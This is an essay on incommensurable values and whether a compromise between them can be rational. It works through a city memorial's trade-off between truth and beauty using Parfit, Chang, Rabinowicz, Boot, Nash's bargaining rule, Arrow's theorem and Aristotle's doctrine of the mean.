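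Forrester also objects that if hard cases arise from how people use "better", then a change in usage could make a legal career better than a musical one when it wasn't before, which he thinks is impossible. A defender of vagueness can answer that the careers would stay as they were and the word would come to express a slightly different relation. Some philosophers, including Timothy Williamson, think that vagueness is a kind of ignorance. If they are right, the explanation from vagueness is not a rival to Forrester's.

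If "better" is vague, there is no definite answer to whether A or B is better for the council, although it might have good practical reasons to settle on an answer. Legislatures do something similar when they set an exact age of adulthood. But this vagueness gives the council no reason to prefer a mixture, since it could just as easily settle on A or B.

### Parfit's two poets and a novelist

Derek Parfit thought that relations of value could be imprecise. In his example, two poets and a novelist are competing for a literary prize. The Novelist is neither better nor worse than the First Poet, and the Second Poet is slightly better than the First. Parfit thought that the Second Poet need not be better than the Novelist. If so, as in the small improvement argument, the First Poet and the Novelist can't be exactly equal, but they might be roughly equal or, as he later put it, imprecisely equally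 good.

When Parfit called a poet and a novelist "roughly equal", he meant that there is no exact difference in merit between them, not that the difference is small or that the choice hardly matters. Two people of roughly the same height, by contrast, still have exact heights, and one may be three millimetres taller. Parfit denied that the imprecision was due to vague concepts or lack of knowledge, and thought it would remain even if we knew all the facts. He said the same about two painful ordeals that differ greatly in length and intensity, since no scale gives the precise importance of each.

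The view fits the way we seem to compare similar things more precisely than dissimilar ones. As Chang explains, Parfit thought we could compare two poets more precisely than a poet and a historian. We may be unable to say that the historian is 20 units better, but we might be able to give a rough range. Likewise, a juror can confidently say that D is slightly better than A, but she may only be able to say that neither is much better or worse than B.

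It is hard to say what imprecise equality is, beyond the fact that neither option is better and a small improvement doesn't change this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the notion elusive. Chang interprets it to mean that one of the writers is better but nobody can say by how much. That would make the notion clear enough, but it is hard to reconcile with Parfit's description of the case, in which neither writer is worse than the other.

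Dorr and colleagues suggest a simpler account of why people find rough equality natural. A hiring committee might say that two candidates have equally good CVs, and it would be pedantic to object that the first candidate would then have been ahead if she had taught one more class. The committee members may be sorting CVs into broad grades and ignoring differences within a grade. Once someone mentions the extra class, they start using finer grades. If the same thing happens in the small improvement argument, each premise may be true by the standard people have in mind when they hear it, although no single standard makes all of them true.

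If Parfit is right, a compromise between truth and beauty can't have exact terms, but some terms may still be clearly wrong. For instance, a council that cut half the record to make the lettering slightly more elegant would have given up too much truth for beauty on any rough estimate. Boot, who argued that some options are not even roughly equal, would expect less guidance from such rough comparisons.

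### Chang's parity

Chang proposes a fourth relation, parity, which holds between two comparable things when neither is better and they are too different to be equally good. In her example, neither Mozart nor Michelangelo seems less creative than the other, but their creativity took such different forms that it would be wrong to call them equally creative.

Chang's chaining argument is meant to show that Mozart and Michelangelo are nevertheless comparable in creativity. A very uninspired sculptor is clearly less creative than Mozart, and therefore comparable with him. A series of sculptors could lead from this one up to Michelangelo, each slightly better than the last in a single respect. Chang claims that if two very different things are comparable, a small change of this kind can't make them incomparable. So every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo, is comparable with Mozart.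 If neither Michelangelo nor Mozart is more creative and they aren't equally creative, they must stand in some other positive relation.

Elson and others have objected that this is a version of the paradox of the heap. Removing one grain of sand never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, but if it never did, a single grain would be a heap. If we accept Chang's principle, we must similarly accept that a step that seems harmless each time remains harmless however often we repeat it.

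The problem becomes clearer if we use the same chain with "less creative" in place of "comparable". The uninspired sculptor is less creative than Mozart. A small improvement in one respect doesn't seem enough to change that, so the second sculptor is also less creative than Mozart, and by the same reasoning so is Michelangelo. Chang can't accept this. She has to say that somewhere in the series a small improvement takes a sculptor from being worse than Mozart to being on a par with him. But then it is unclear why a small improvement could not also make a sculptor incomparable with Mozart. She might answer that losing all comparability is a bigger change than moving from one positive relation to another. But this assumes that parity is a positive relation, which the chaining argument was supposed to establish.

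Even if the chaining argument failed, parity might still exist. Chang's view is attractive in practice because she holds that only a positive relation between options can justify choosing one of them. On her view, the council can be justified in building either A or B if they are on a par, but neither choice can be objectively correct if they are incomparable. When A and B are on a par, the council may also choose a compromise that isn't worse than A or B, but it can act reasonably without compromising.

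### Permissible preferences

Wlodek Rabinowicz, developing an idea of Joshua Gert's, explains parity in terms of what people may reasonably prefer. One option is better than another when reason requires us to prefer it, and two options are equally good when reason requires indifference. They are on a par when reason permits us to prefer either. Rabinowicz defines Parfit's imprecise equality in the same way, so on his account it is the same relation as Chang's parity.

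A model of this account starts with every permissible ordering of the options from best to worst. If D ranks above A in all of them, then D is better than A. If A ranks above B in some and below B in others, then A and B are incommensurable. This difference doesn't mean that any of the orderings is mistaken.

Rabinowicz's account allows for more relations than Chang's four. Someone comparing two options can prefer the first, prefer the second, be indifferent or have no preference at all. Each of these attitudes may be rationally permissible or impermissible, but at least one must be permissible, which leaves 15 combinations. Rabinowicz grants that these are only logical possibilities. Two options are incomparable when the only permissible attitude is to have no preference at all.

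We can apply the model to the memorial by letting reasonable jurors give truth any weight from 0.4 to 0.6 and beauty the rest. If the weight on truth is w, A's score is 9w + 2(1 − w), or 2 + 7w, and B's score is 2w + 9(1 − w), or 9 − 7w. A scores higher when w is above 0.5, and B scores higher when w is below 0.5. Since the permissible weights include both cases, the two are unranked.

| Design | Truth, beauty | Beats B when truth's weight is | Result |
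|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9, 2 | above 0.5 | Unranked |
| D | 9, 3 | above about 0.46 | Unranked |
| A with more truth | 10, 2 | above about 0.47 | Unranked |
| A with much more beauty | 9, 6 | above 0.3 | Better than B |

Raising A's truth mark to 10 lowers the weight it needs to about 0.47, but jurors may still use weights between 0.4 and 0.47, which favour B. Raising its beauty mark to 6 makes A win at every permissible weight, though a mark just above 4.3 would have been enough. The model therefore explains why small improvements leave two options unranked while large ones don't, without assuming a mysterious gap between them.

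It also allows some unranked options to be closer to a ranking than others. Hájek and Rabinowicz use it to define how close one option comes to being better than, worse than or as good as another, and they interpret these degrees as degrees of commensurability. A simple measure is the share of permissible orderings that rank one option above the other. If every weight between 0.4 and 0.6 counts equally, A beats B on half of the range, A with a truth mark of 10 beats B on two thirds, and D beats B on about 69 per cent. None of these designs is better than B, but D comes closest.

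Dorr and colleagues object that, on Rabinowicz's definitions, A can be at least as good as B, and B not at least as good as A, without A being better. Suppose the permissible weights ran only from 0.5 to 0.6, and jurors had to be indifferent between A and B at 0.5 and prefer A at any higher weight. Each juror would then be rationally required to prefer A or be indifferent, which for Rabinowicz makes A at least as good as B. B would not be at least as good as A, but A wouldn't be better, since indifference would be permissible. Rabinowicz seems willing to accept this result. Those who find it absurd will need different definitions, although the objection affects only cases where jurors may be indifferent or prefer one option but may not prefer the other.

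Gustafsson argues that if Chang's reasoning gives us a fourth relation of value, similar reasoning gives us a fourth relation of preference. The explanation of parity in terms of ordinary preferences would then be incomplete.

The worked example makes the large assumptions that the jury's marks are cardinal and that weighted marks for truth and beauty can be added. Each weight on truth therefore sets an exchange rate. At 0.5, one point of truth makes up for one point of beauty, at 0.4 for two thirds of a point, and at 0.6 for one and a half. The example has many common measures but no reason to use one rather than another. Finnis and Grisez would reject all of these rates, since they hold that no amount of one basic good is, as such, worth more than an amount of another. A councillor who thinks that no amount of beauty could make up for leaving out the forced labourers would also reject them,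 at least where the names are concerned.

Rabinowicz's own model requires only orderings, and people can rank designs without scoring them. The critics could therefore keep the model and list the permissible orderings directly. They would then need another way to determine how much beauty A has to gain before everyone must prefer it to B. Even with weights, the model doesn't explain why a weight of 0.6 is permissible and 0.61 is not. If the limits of the range are blurred, vagueness returns there.

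Under those assumptions, the mixture C scores 5 at every weight, so it beats A when truth's weight is below about 0.43 and beats B when that weight is above about 0.57. C is therefore unranked against each of them. But at every weight either A or B scores at least 5.5, so no permissible ordering puts C first.

Now suppose instead that one weight in the range is correct but nobody knows which. C is then certainly not the best design. It is slightly safer, since it always scores 5, while A or B could score only 4.8. But if every weight is equally likely, A and B each average 5.5, so by choosing C the council would give up half a point on average to avoid a possible loss of 0.2. If it is indeterminate which weight is correct, some design is definitely better than C, although neither A nor B definitely is. A stronger mixture, with 6 for truth and 6 for beauty, would rank first at weights between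 about 0.43 and 0.57, and the council could then have a good reason to build it on any of these views.

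## Whether values can be mixed in proportion

People who face a conflict of values often say that they are looking for the right balance. Boot argues that when the values are incommensurable, there is no such balance to find. His target is what he calls a principled compromise, one whose terms follow from rationally assigned weights. Applied to the memorial, his argument runs as follows:

1. A mixture of truth and beauty is the right one only if its proportions follow from an exchange rate between the two.
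2. There is an exchange rate only if some amount of truth is worth as much as some amount of beauty.
3. If truth and beauty are incommensurable, no amount of one is worth as much as any amount of the other.
4. Therefore no mixture of truth and beauty is the right one.

The conclusion still allows the city to build a mixture. But Boot thinks that reasonable people will mix the values in different proportions, and that any proportion the city adopts will be partly arbitrary.

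Boot thinks talk of splitting the difference misleads people about conflicts between incommensurable values. He takes an example from the philosopher Avishai Margalit, who holds that parties who recognise each other's claims as legitimate should settle not too far from the middle. In Boot's version of the biblical story, Abraham wants to buy a burial plot for his wife. Ephron asks for 400 pieces of silver, Abraham offers 300, and they agree on 350. (In Genesis, Abraham pays the full 400.) "Halfway" has a clear meaning here because both men are counting silver, and each concedes 50 pieces.

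A common currency gives the two sides a midpoint but doesn't make it fair, since Ephron could have moved it to 400 by asking for 500. If the historians on the jury give up some truth and the sculptors give up some beauty, nobody can say whether they have met halfway unless some loss of truth equals some loss of beauty.

Boot (2016), in *The Right Balance*, explains the second step by comparing values with physical substances. The weight of a lump of metal depends on its size and density, so we can't tell which of two lumps is heavier from their sizes alone. Likewise, knowing that one option has much more privacy and another much more economic benefit doesn't tell us which has more value overall. We also need to know, at least roughly, how much economic benefit a given amount of privacy is worth.

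Boot's main case is a dispute over night flights at Heathrow Airport, in which the European Court of Human Rights had to weigh residents' privacy against the economic benefit of the flights. The judges would not have needed an exchange rate between the two if privacy had absolute priority or if the economic benefit had been negligible, but Boot thinks neither was true. A chamber of the court found for the residents by five votes to two, and the Grand Chamber later found for the government by twelve to five. The judges' disagreement is weak evidence that there was no right balance, because judges also disagree about questions that have answers. The Grand Chamber also allowed the government some discretion, so a judge could vote for the government without thinking its policy struck the best balance.

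The definition of incommensurable values is not enough to support the third step. Two designs could be equally good even if truth and beauty had no common unit, just as one design can be better than another without being better by some number of units. Boot quotes W. D. Ross, who found it unintelligible that an amount of one value could equal an amount of a quite different one. But Boot accepts that an enormous economic benefit can outweigh a tiny loss of privacy. If one can outweigh the other, it isn't obvious why it would make no sense for them to be equal.

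The third step depends mainly on what Boot calls the large improvement argument, which he also used about welfare and health care. Suppose neither side outweighs the other when the night flights raise regional growth and cut unemployment by 3 per cent. If 6 per cent would still not settle the matter, the benefits at 3 per cent were not even roughly equal to the lost privacy. Anyone who thinks that doubling the benefits would settle it can resist this conclusion, but must then say roughly how large the benefits would have to be to equal the lost privacy.

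### Weights, shares and units

A proportional mixture can give each value either a fixed share or a fixed weight. To give them fixed shares, the council could reserve half of the memorial's surface for text and half for sculpture. It can measure both halves in square metres, so it doesn't need an exchange rate between truth and beauty to divide the surface. But area doesn't measure truth or beauty, and the first square metre of text may convey far more truth than the tenth. Nothing about the surface shows that half is the right share, so the division would be exact but still arbitrary, as Boot would expect.

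With fixed weights, a jury can give both truth and beauty substantial weight and still end up building one of the extremes. Suppose the city could commission any design between A and B, with the marks for truth and beauty always adding up to 11. If truth has 60 per cent of the weight, the winner is A, the full record, rather than a memorial that is 60 per cent record, because each extra point of truth means losing only one point of beauty. If truth has 40 per cent of the weight, B wins. At exactly 50 per cent, all the designs tie, including the even mixture.

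If the jury can choose only A, B or C, the result also depends on how it combines each design's two marks and on the scale used for each mark. The jury could add the marks, multiply them, or judge the design by the lower one. The table shows the results when both marks are out of 10 and when beauty is out of 100 instead.

| Rule | Beauty out of | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the marks | 10 | 11 | 11 | 10 | A and B tie |
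| Add the marks | 100 | 29 | 92 | 55 | B |
| Take the lower mark | 10 | 2 | 2 | 5 | C |
| Take the lower mark | 100 | 9 | 2 | 5 | A |
| Multiply the marks | 10 | 18 | 18 | 25 | C |
| Multiply the marks | 100 | 180 | 180 | 250 | C |

When the marks are added, B wins on the second set only because the jury used larger numbers for beauty. The council could correct this by dividing each beauty mark by ten before adding. But without the exchange rate, it can't know that ten is the right divisor rather than seven or thirteen.

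C did not come first at any weight from 0.4 to 0.6, and it can't come first by adding weighted scores, whatever the weights and units. This is because the average of A and B is better than C on both values, and either A or B must score at least as high as that average. Yet C is undominated, meaning that no available design is at least as good on both values and better on at least one.

Weighted addition rules C out at every exchange rate between truth and beauty, including rates that nobody on the jury accepts, so the method itself is biased against some mixtures. Someone who believes in a common measure might still say that C deserves to lose, because it gives up four points of truth for three of beauty compared with A, and four points of beauty for three of truth compared with B. That criticism is fair if a point of truth is worth about as much as a point of beauty.

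Judging each design by its lower mark favours mixtures instead. The rule resembles John Rawls's Difference Principle, which allows economic inequalities only if they benefit the worst-off as much as possible. Boot mentions this principle as a possible compromise between welfare and fairness that needs no weights. In his example, the poorest group earns 200 under an egalitarian policy, 300 under the Difference Principle and 100 under a policy that produces more welfare in total. These are all sums of money, so we can see which is lowest. But in the memorial competition, the jury has to know whether A is more truthful than it is beautiful. When both marks are out of 10, A gets 9 for truthfulness and 2 for beauty, so its lower mark is 2. Marking beauty out of 100 turns that 2 into 20, so A's lower mark becomes 9 and A overtakes C.

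The jury could try to remove the units by giving 0 to the worst design on each value and 1 to the best. A then gets 1 for truth and 0 for beauty, B gets the reverse, and C gets about 0.43 for each. These new marks are the same whether the original marks were out of 10 or 100. If the jury adds each design's new marks, A and B tie at 1 and C gets about 0.86.

Unfortunately, the totals now depend on which designs are entered. Suppose someone submits a hopeless design whose original marks are 2 for truth and 0 for beauty. It becomes the worst design for beauty, which raises A's beauty mark from 0 to 0.22 and its total from 1 to 1.22. B's total stays at 1, so the hopeless design breaks the tie between A and B in A's favour.

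### Nash's product rule

Multiplying the marks avoids both problems. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a rule by which two people bargaining with each other choose the outcome with the largest product of their gains, counted from what each would have without an agreement. If we replace the two people with truth and beauty and count from zero, C wins with 25, and A and B get 18 each. Marking beauty out of 100 multiplies every product by ten, so the order stays the same. Any other change of unit in either column also preserves the order.

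The product rule, which multiplies a design's scores on each value, is a good reply to the claim that a rule for compromise needs a common unit. It does contain a rate of exchange, but the rate is in percentages, so doubling a design's truth makes up for halving its beauty. Percentages don't need a shared unit. We can say that one room is 10 per cent longer than another and its lamp 10 per cent brighter.

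However, the rule depends on more than the order of the marks, even though it doesn't depend on their units. Suppose the jury's marks for truth show only which designs are more truthful. Squaring them would then lose no information, since 81, 4 and 25 put the designs in the same order as 9, 2 and 5. But the products become 162 for A, 36 for B and 125 for C, so A wins instead of C. Squaring the marks for truth is the same as counting truth twice in the multiplication. The rule therefore doesn't avoid the question of weights, because counting each value once is already a decision about how heavily each should count.

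The rule also needs a meaningful zero. If the jury counts from −10 on both values instead of from 0, the products are 228 for A, 228 for B and 225 for C, and the mixture loses. The shift has to be fairly large, because C stays ahead until the baseline is 7 points below zero. But a smaller change to the baseline for one value can be enough. Suppose the square is currently a pleasant lawn that the jury would give 3 for beauty and 0 for truth, and we count each design's gain over the lawn. A is then a loss for beauty, and B wins because its product is 2 times 6, or 12, while C's is 5 times 2, or 10.

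In a negotiation, the baseline is what each side will have if the talks fail, and people often know roughly what that is. Truth and beauty have no such baseline. The council could measure each design's truth and beauty against the lawn without a memorial, a blank slab, or the worst memorial it can imagine, which might contain false statements. Each baseline seems defensible, but they don't all lead to the same design.

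Nash justified multiplying the two people's gains by proving that only this rule meets four conditions: (1) no available outcome is better for both people than the one chosen, (2) the rule treats them symmetrically, (3) changing the scale used for either person's gains doesn't affect the result, and (4) removing outcomes that wouldn't have been chosen doesn't affect it either. His theorem concerns convex sets of outcomes, which contain every point on the straight line between any two of their outcomes. Bargainers can usually fill in such a line with lotteries, because an even chance of two outcomes is worth the average of the two to each of them.

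Nash's theorem applies to convex sets, and three memorial designs don't form one. The council could make the set convex by allowing lotteries, but then C would no longer win. A coin toss between A and B averages 5.5 for both truth and beauty and has a product of 30.25, so it would be the choice under Nash's theorem. That may be a fair way to settle a dispute between historians and sculptors, but the memorial built would score 9 on one value and 2 on the other. The council can still multiply the marks of the three designs, but Nash's theorem doesn't justify doing so.

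Design D, which has 9 for truth and 3 for beauty, causes another difficulty. Its product is 27, so it beats C, although it is only a slightly more beautiful version of A. One extra point of beauty raises the product by half because A had so little beauty. A and B have the same product, so if the product measured how good the designs are, they would be equally good and D would be better than both. This contradicts two judgments in the small improvement argument. Someone who accepts that argument can use the product to reach a decision, but not to measure the designs' value.

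So Boot is wrong if he means that no rule can mix values without a common unit. But he can reply that the council needs a reason to multiply rather than add, to count each value once, and to start from one baseline rather than another. If truth and beauty don't supply those reasons, the proportions are still partly arbitrary.

### Arrow's theorem for values instead of voters

The trouble with these rules is systematic. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved a theorem about voters that also applies, with some changes, to values. Arrow asked how to combine several people's rankings of three or more options into one ranking for the group. We can similarly ask how to combine rankings of memorials by truth, beauty and perhaps other values into a single ranking.

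Arrow set out several conditions that such a method should meet. It must work whatever the separate rankings are. It must always produce a complete ranking, with no gaps or cycles. If one design is ahead of another on every value, it must be ahead overall. And the overall order of two designs must depend only on how each value ranks those two, a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives. He proved that any method that meets these conditions has a dictator. Applied to values, this means that if the dictator is truth, for example, a more truthful design always ranks above a less truthful one, however ugly it is. The other values matter only when two designs are equally truthful.

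The simplest method that fails is a majority vote in which each value counts as one vote. Suppose three new designs rank X, Y, Z on truth, Y, Z, X on beauty, and Z, X, Y on justice. X then beats Y on two of the three values, Y beats Z on two, and Z beats X on two. *Beyond Arrow* (2026), a paper on ranking machine-learning models by several criteria, notes that Condorcet described this kind of cycle among voters in 1785.

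A rough argument with two values shows why one of them has to win. Suppose a method treats every conflict between truth and beauty as a tie. Design A is more truthful than design B, and B is more beautiful than A, so they tie. Now take a design C that is slightly better than A on both values but still less beautiful than B. C must beat A but tie with B. As in the small improvement argument, these results can't all belong to one complete ranking, so a method that produces a complete ranking can't treat every conflict as a tie. If it treats all conflicts alike, the same value has to win each time, because the method uses only the order of the designs on each value and not how far apart they are.

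Amartya Sen extended the theorem to cardinal marks, which show how far apart the designs are. He found that they don't help if each value's unit and zero can change independently of the others. When we compare only two designs, a change of unit can turn A's lead of 7 points for truth into 0.7 or 70, so the only information left is that A is ahead. Under Sen's conditions, one value still decides every strict ranking.

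A defender of compromise has to drop at least one of these conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* reports a remark that the theorem shows the impossibility of doing too much with too little information. The defender can therefore try to do less or use more information.

Someone who believes that options can be incommensurable doesn't accept that every ranking must be complete. She can rank D above A and leave the other pairs unranked. *Partial Rankings of Optimizers* (2024), a paper about computer algorithms, observes that established methods of comparison usually aim for a complete ranking despite Arrow's theorem. Giving up a complete ranking is reasonable, but it only makes the mixture, C, permissible. A, B and C remain unranked against each other, so the council has no more reason to build C than to build B.

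One could also let the overall ranking contain cycles. *Intransitivity in Theory and in the Real World* (2015) concludes that cycles are inevitable when preferences combine incommensurable criteria in a way that meets Arrow's other conditions. But a jury that prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X will always prefer another option to the one it chooses, a problem that the partial ranking avoids.

Another possibility is to drop the condition that the method must work for every set of rankings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three bears who have to agree on the temperature of their porridge. One likes it hot, one likes it cold, and the third prefers it warm and likes it less the further it is from warm, with cold worst of all. A majority then prefers warm porridge to hot and to cold. The economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that one option always beats each of the others by majority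 vote when the number of voters is odd, the options can be arranged along a single line, and each voter likes options less the further they are in either direction from a favourite.

The memorial could have the same structure. From most text to least, the designs are A, C and B. Truth favours more text and beauty favours less. Suppose the city also cares about how well the memorial suits the annual ceremony, where people read out a short passage, and C suits this best. C, the mixture, then wins without any marks, because it beats A on beauty and suitability and beats B on truth and suitability.

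This method is weak because it treats values as if they were voters, and there is no obvious way to count values. If the historians divide truth into accuracy and completeness, truth gets two votes instead of one, and C still beats B but only ties with A. If they divide truth into three parts, A beats C by three votes to two. If truth and beauty are the only values, every pair of A, B and C ties.

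We can also drop independence. The jury does this when it sets each scale by the best and worst designs in the competition, which is why the hopeless entry could change the result. *Beyond Arrow* notes a similar instability in some procedures for ranking models, where the order can change when the set of models changes. But independence is a stronger condition than its full name suggests. As the political theorist Gerry Mackie points out, it forbids us to use voters' opinions of Ralph Nader when we ask whether Americans preferred Al Gore to George W. Bush in 2000, although Nader was on the ballot. The other designs may likewise be relevant, because they show how much beauty a sculptor could achieve on this site, though a design that nobody would build doesn't seem relevant in that way.

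Or the defender could use more information. *Joint aggregation of cardinal and ordinal evaluations* (2021), a study of how to combine judges' marks and rankings in a student paper competition, reports a proof by Ralph Keeney that averaging marks meets all of Arrow's conditions. That works if a point means the same on every scale being averaged. Judges who mark the same papers on the same scale may come close to this, but averaging marks for truth and beauty requires the common measure whose existence is in doubt. *Partial Rankings of Optimizers* makes a similar point about criteria on different scales. The product rule requires less, since it needs a meaningful zero for each value but no shared unit. It escapes Sen's version of the theorem because moving a value's zero can now change the result.

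The remaining option is to accept a dictator. This would be unfair to voters, but values can't be treated unfairly. The council might rightly give justice this role when deciding whether to name the forced labourers. Giving it to truth in every conflict with beauty is much harder to defend. A hideous memorial would then be better than a masterpiece if it had one more correct date. This conflicts with the judgment that a great deal of one value can outrank a trivial amount of another.

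It may also matter less than it seems if one value is on the winning side in a single decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the theorist Aanund Hylland, who pointed out that, given only one set of rankings, a "dictator" may just be someone who agrees with the result on every issue. If the council is choosing one memorial, not writing a rule for all future ones, it can choose A without making truth supreme. But it then needs a reason for choosing A that doesn't come from a general rule.

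Of these options, giving up the complete ranking fits best with the belief that some designs are incommensurable, but it is the least useful for showing that C is the right choice. The options that can favour C all need something more, such as a meaningful zero, a way of counting values, or a reason to let other designs affect the comparison.

### Goods that lose their point when divided

All of this assumes that a mixture keeps a reasonable part of each value, which Boot doubts is always true. Paul Gauguin gave up a promising banking career and left his family for Tahiti, where he could develop his talent fully. Boot suggests that if he had tried to balance painting with family life, he would have excelled at neither, and it isn't clear that this would have been better than one of the extremes.

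Boot supports this with a passage from the philosopher Robert Merrihew Adams, who thinks a balanced life has its own excellence. Adams adds that "values of extravagance", which we often find in saints, can inspire more astonished admiration. If he is right, balance is one of the competing values, and we can't assume that more of it is better.

The memorial may involve goods of this kind. B carries only names, and its power may come partly from having nothing else on it. Adding two panels of extracts from letters might ruin it rather than make it slightly less beautiful. Shortening a record can also reduce its value by more than the cut in length suggests. If the shortened version keeps the letters home but omits the commanders' blunders, visitors may leave with a false picture of the war, which could be worse than no picture.

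The jury's marks should already reflect some of this. If the short record misleads people, C should have 2 or 3 for truth instead of 5, and the product rule might no longer favour it. With 3, for example, its product would be 15, which is less than 18. But the greatness of an uncompromising work doesn't obviously belong under truth or beauty. If it counts, it is a further value, and adjusting those two marks won't account for it.

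Other goods keep most of their value when divided. Visitors may remember the first three letters they read and very little of the next thirty, so a record half as long could keep most of what matters. A mixture of such goods can be better than the average of the two extremes, as a design that scores 6 for truth and 6 for beauty would be. Gauguin's case is therefore not evidence against mixtures in general, but it does show that the council can't use the amount of truth or beauty it puts into a mixture to predict how much will survive.

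### Replies to Boot

Few critics, if any, seem to have answered Boot by name, but he discusses several philosophers whose views imply a reply. Sen holds that deciding between incommensurable values may not be a problem if our priorities or weights are clear enough. Boot answers that the whole difficulty is that they aren't clear, and he quotes G. A. Cohen's complaint that philosophers like to end their articles by leaving the weights to future work that nobody ever does. Boot's answer is fair to anyone who expects reason to supply the weights. It is less effective if a city may simply adopt weights and apply them consistently, which would at least treat similar cases alike.

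Michael Stocker points out that ordinary moral judgments are full of mixtures and trade-offs between different values. He argues that either these judgments are unacceptable, which seems incredible, or the lack of a common unit is no obstacle to them. Boot calls this a false dilemma. Many everyday choices are trivial and need no justification, so the ease with which we make them doesn't show that we can justify choices about justice or about life and death.

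Boot's answer doesn't cover every case that Stocker could use. A father who has to divide an evening between a sick child and an urgent deadline isn't making a trivial choice, and he can clearly divide it badly. But this shows only that some divisions are worse than others, which Boot can accept because he thinks options are comparable when the difference on one side is slight. Stocker would need to show that one division is best, and the example doesn't do that.

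The philosopher Nien-hê Hsieh holds that if two things are comparable by some overall standard and neither is better, they are equally good. That would give Boot's opponents the point of equality they need. Boot replies that an overall standard can have several parts that lack a common unit. Being a good memorial, for example, includes truth, beauty and justice, and having one phrase for all three doesn't give us a way to combine them. Hsieh would also have to say that D is better than B if A and B are equally good, which many people will find hard to accept.

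Chang and Parfit reply more moderately that hard cases involve imprecise equality. Parfit thought that a person might reasonably save her own life rather than the lives of strangers, whether there were two or two thousand. He concluded that the relative strength of the two reasons is very imprecise. Boot finds this an odd use of the word "equality", since making one side a thousand times larger doesn't settle the choice. But he grants that Chang and Parfit could keep the word, because his argument requires only that such large improvements leave the choice open. He has also argued against Chang that even if parity exists, it would leave the final choice just as arbitrary.

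If the imprecision is that large, no exact rate follows from the values, whatever we call the relation. But a very wide range can still have limits. Someone who thinks she may save herself instead of two thousand strangers might not think so if there were a million, and a council that can't say how much text C should have may be sure that one sentence is too little. The fourth step of Boot's argument rules out a single right mixture but leaves open whether some mixtures are clearly wrong.

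Ronald Dworkin rejected the idea that such questions have no right answer. Writing about law, he thought a judge who worked long enough would almost always find one side at least marginally stronger. He saw a tie as a single point at the centre of a scale, and thought it absurd to claim that every hard case fell exactly there. Boot answers that if one side can improve greatly and still not become the stronger, the undecided cases occupy a wide range of the scale instead of a point, so it is not absurd to find many of them.

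Dworkin also suggested that hard cases are hard because they are complex. Boot replies that the difficulty remains in simple examples with only two values and everything else held equal. That seems right about complexity, but it doesn't rule out another kind of ignorance. The jury knows every mark that A and B received and still can't say which is better. Someone who thinks there is one correct exchange rate can say that the jury doesn't know it.

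## Whether the middle course is the rational one

Even if no exchange rate fixes the proportions of a mixture, the council might choose C because it lies between A and B. Many people think the middle is reasonable, and they often cite Aristotle. But people who praise moderation may be making any of three claims. The first is that a virtue lies between too much and too little of one thing, as generosity lies between wasting money and hoarding it. The second is that when two good things conflict, the best choice lies somewhere between them. The third is that a moderate temper is itself a virtue.

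Only the claim about two goods would support C, and it doesn't follow from the other two claims. A moderate temper affects how jurors deliberate, but it doesn't commit them to any design. A calm juror who listens to everyone and never exaggerates may conclude that A is the best memorial, and a hothead may insist on C.

### Aristotle's mean

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle argues that the right amount lies between too much and too little, but needn't be halfway between them. He points out that six is halfway between two and ten for everybody. But if ten pounds of food is too much for someone to eat and two pounds is too little, it doesn't follow that his trainer will order six, because six may be too little for Milo, a famous wrestler, and too much for a beginner. Aristotle calls the right amount for each of them the intermediate "relatively to us".

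A virtuous person feels fear, anger and pity at the right times, towards the right people and for the right reasons, which sometimes means feeling them strongly. Young (1996) observes in *The Doctrine of the Mean* that a gentle person will feel moderate anger only when the provocation is moderate. He adds that a temperate person, as Aristotle understands temperance, drinks only in ways consistent with health. If every amount of alcohol is harmful, the temperate amount may be none, which is one end of the scale.

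Aristotle also denied that everything has an acceptable middle. Nobody can commit the right amount of theft or murder, or feel the right amount of envy. He also thought that nobody can have too much courage, because what is intermediate is "in a sense an extreme". A person can be too confident, but courage is the state of getting things like confidence right.

The length of the memorial's text is a good example of Aristotle's mean. Visitors would learn almost nothing from three lines and would stop reading long before the end of three hundred panels. The right length lies somewhere in between and may differ for schoolchildren and historians. Since both extremes fail, the council loses nothing worth having by avoiding them.

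Truth and beauty differ from a pair of opposing vices because both are goods. Boot contrasts cowardice and rashness, which are both bad, with a contemplative life and an adventurous one, which are both good. Modesty is a balance between shyness and shamelessness, and we lose nothing good by choosing it. But a balance between the fairest and the most efficient way of distributing health care is usually less fair than the first and less efficient than the second.

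A defender of C could reply that both extremes are failures, because A is deficient in beauty and B is deficient in truth. That is fair, but by the same standard C is somewhat deficient in both. To show that C's two smaller deficiencies are less bad than A's single large one, the defender needs an exchange rate between truth and beauty, or some other way to weigh one against the other.

### The dispute over courage

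Courage is a harder case for this objection because it seems to be a mean involving two feelings. Zavaliy (2022), in *What Are We Fighting For?*, notes that Aristotle first places courage between cowardice and rashness but then defines it by both fear and confidence. J. O. Urmson gave each feeling its own scale, as *Aristotle's Doctrine of the Mean* (1987) explains. One runs from cowardice to insensitive fearlessness, and the other from a lack of confidence to overconfidence. People can go wrong on both scales at once. Someone with too much fear and too much confidence makes a show of bravery but doesn't hold out when danger comes.

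Pears, in *Aristotle's Analysis of Courage*, calls it "absurd" to put fear and confidence on one homogeneous scale. To show what such a scale would be like, he invents "darage", a virtue concerned only with how much risk to take. A person with darage takes the right amount of risk for no further purpose, rather like a racing driver. A courageous soldier does not desire risk for its own sake. He wants to avoid wounds and death, but he faces them for the sake of victory and because it is noble to do so.

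According to Boot, who relies on Michael Stocker's account of the dispute, David Pears concluded that fear and confidence can't have a joint mean, because having too much of one doesn't mean having too little of the other, and danger doesn't gradually turn into victory.

Yet Pears himself compares the soldier's two desires to a parallelogram of forces when he describes how they lead to one decision. Physicists use this diagram to find the combined effect of two forces acting in different directions, and it works only if both forces are in the same unit. The strengths of two desires may be comparable in this way even if victory and safety have no common measure, since a soldier who wants to run more than he wants to stay will run. However, this explains what the soldier does but does not show whether he ought to do it.

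Pears requires a courageous person's fear to match how bad the wounds would be, so that the person's final desire can match their assessment of the whole undertaking. This assumes that the person can make such an overall assessment, which is in doubt if the values are incommensurable.

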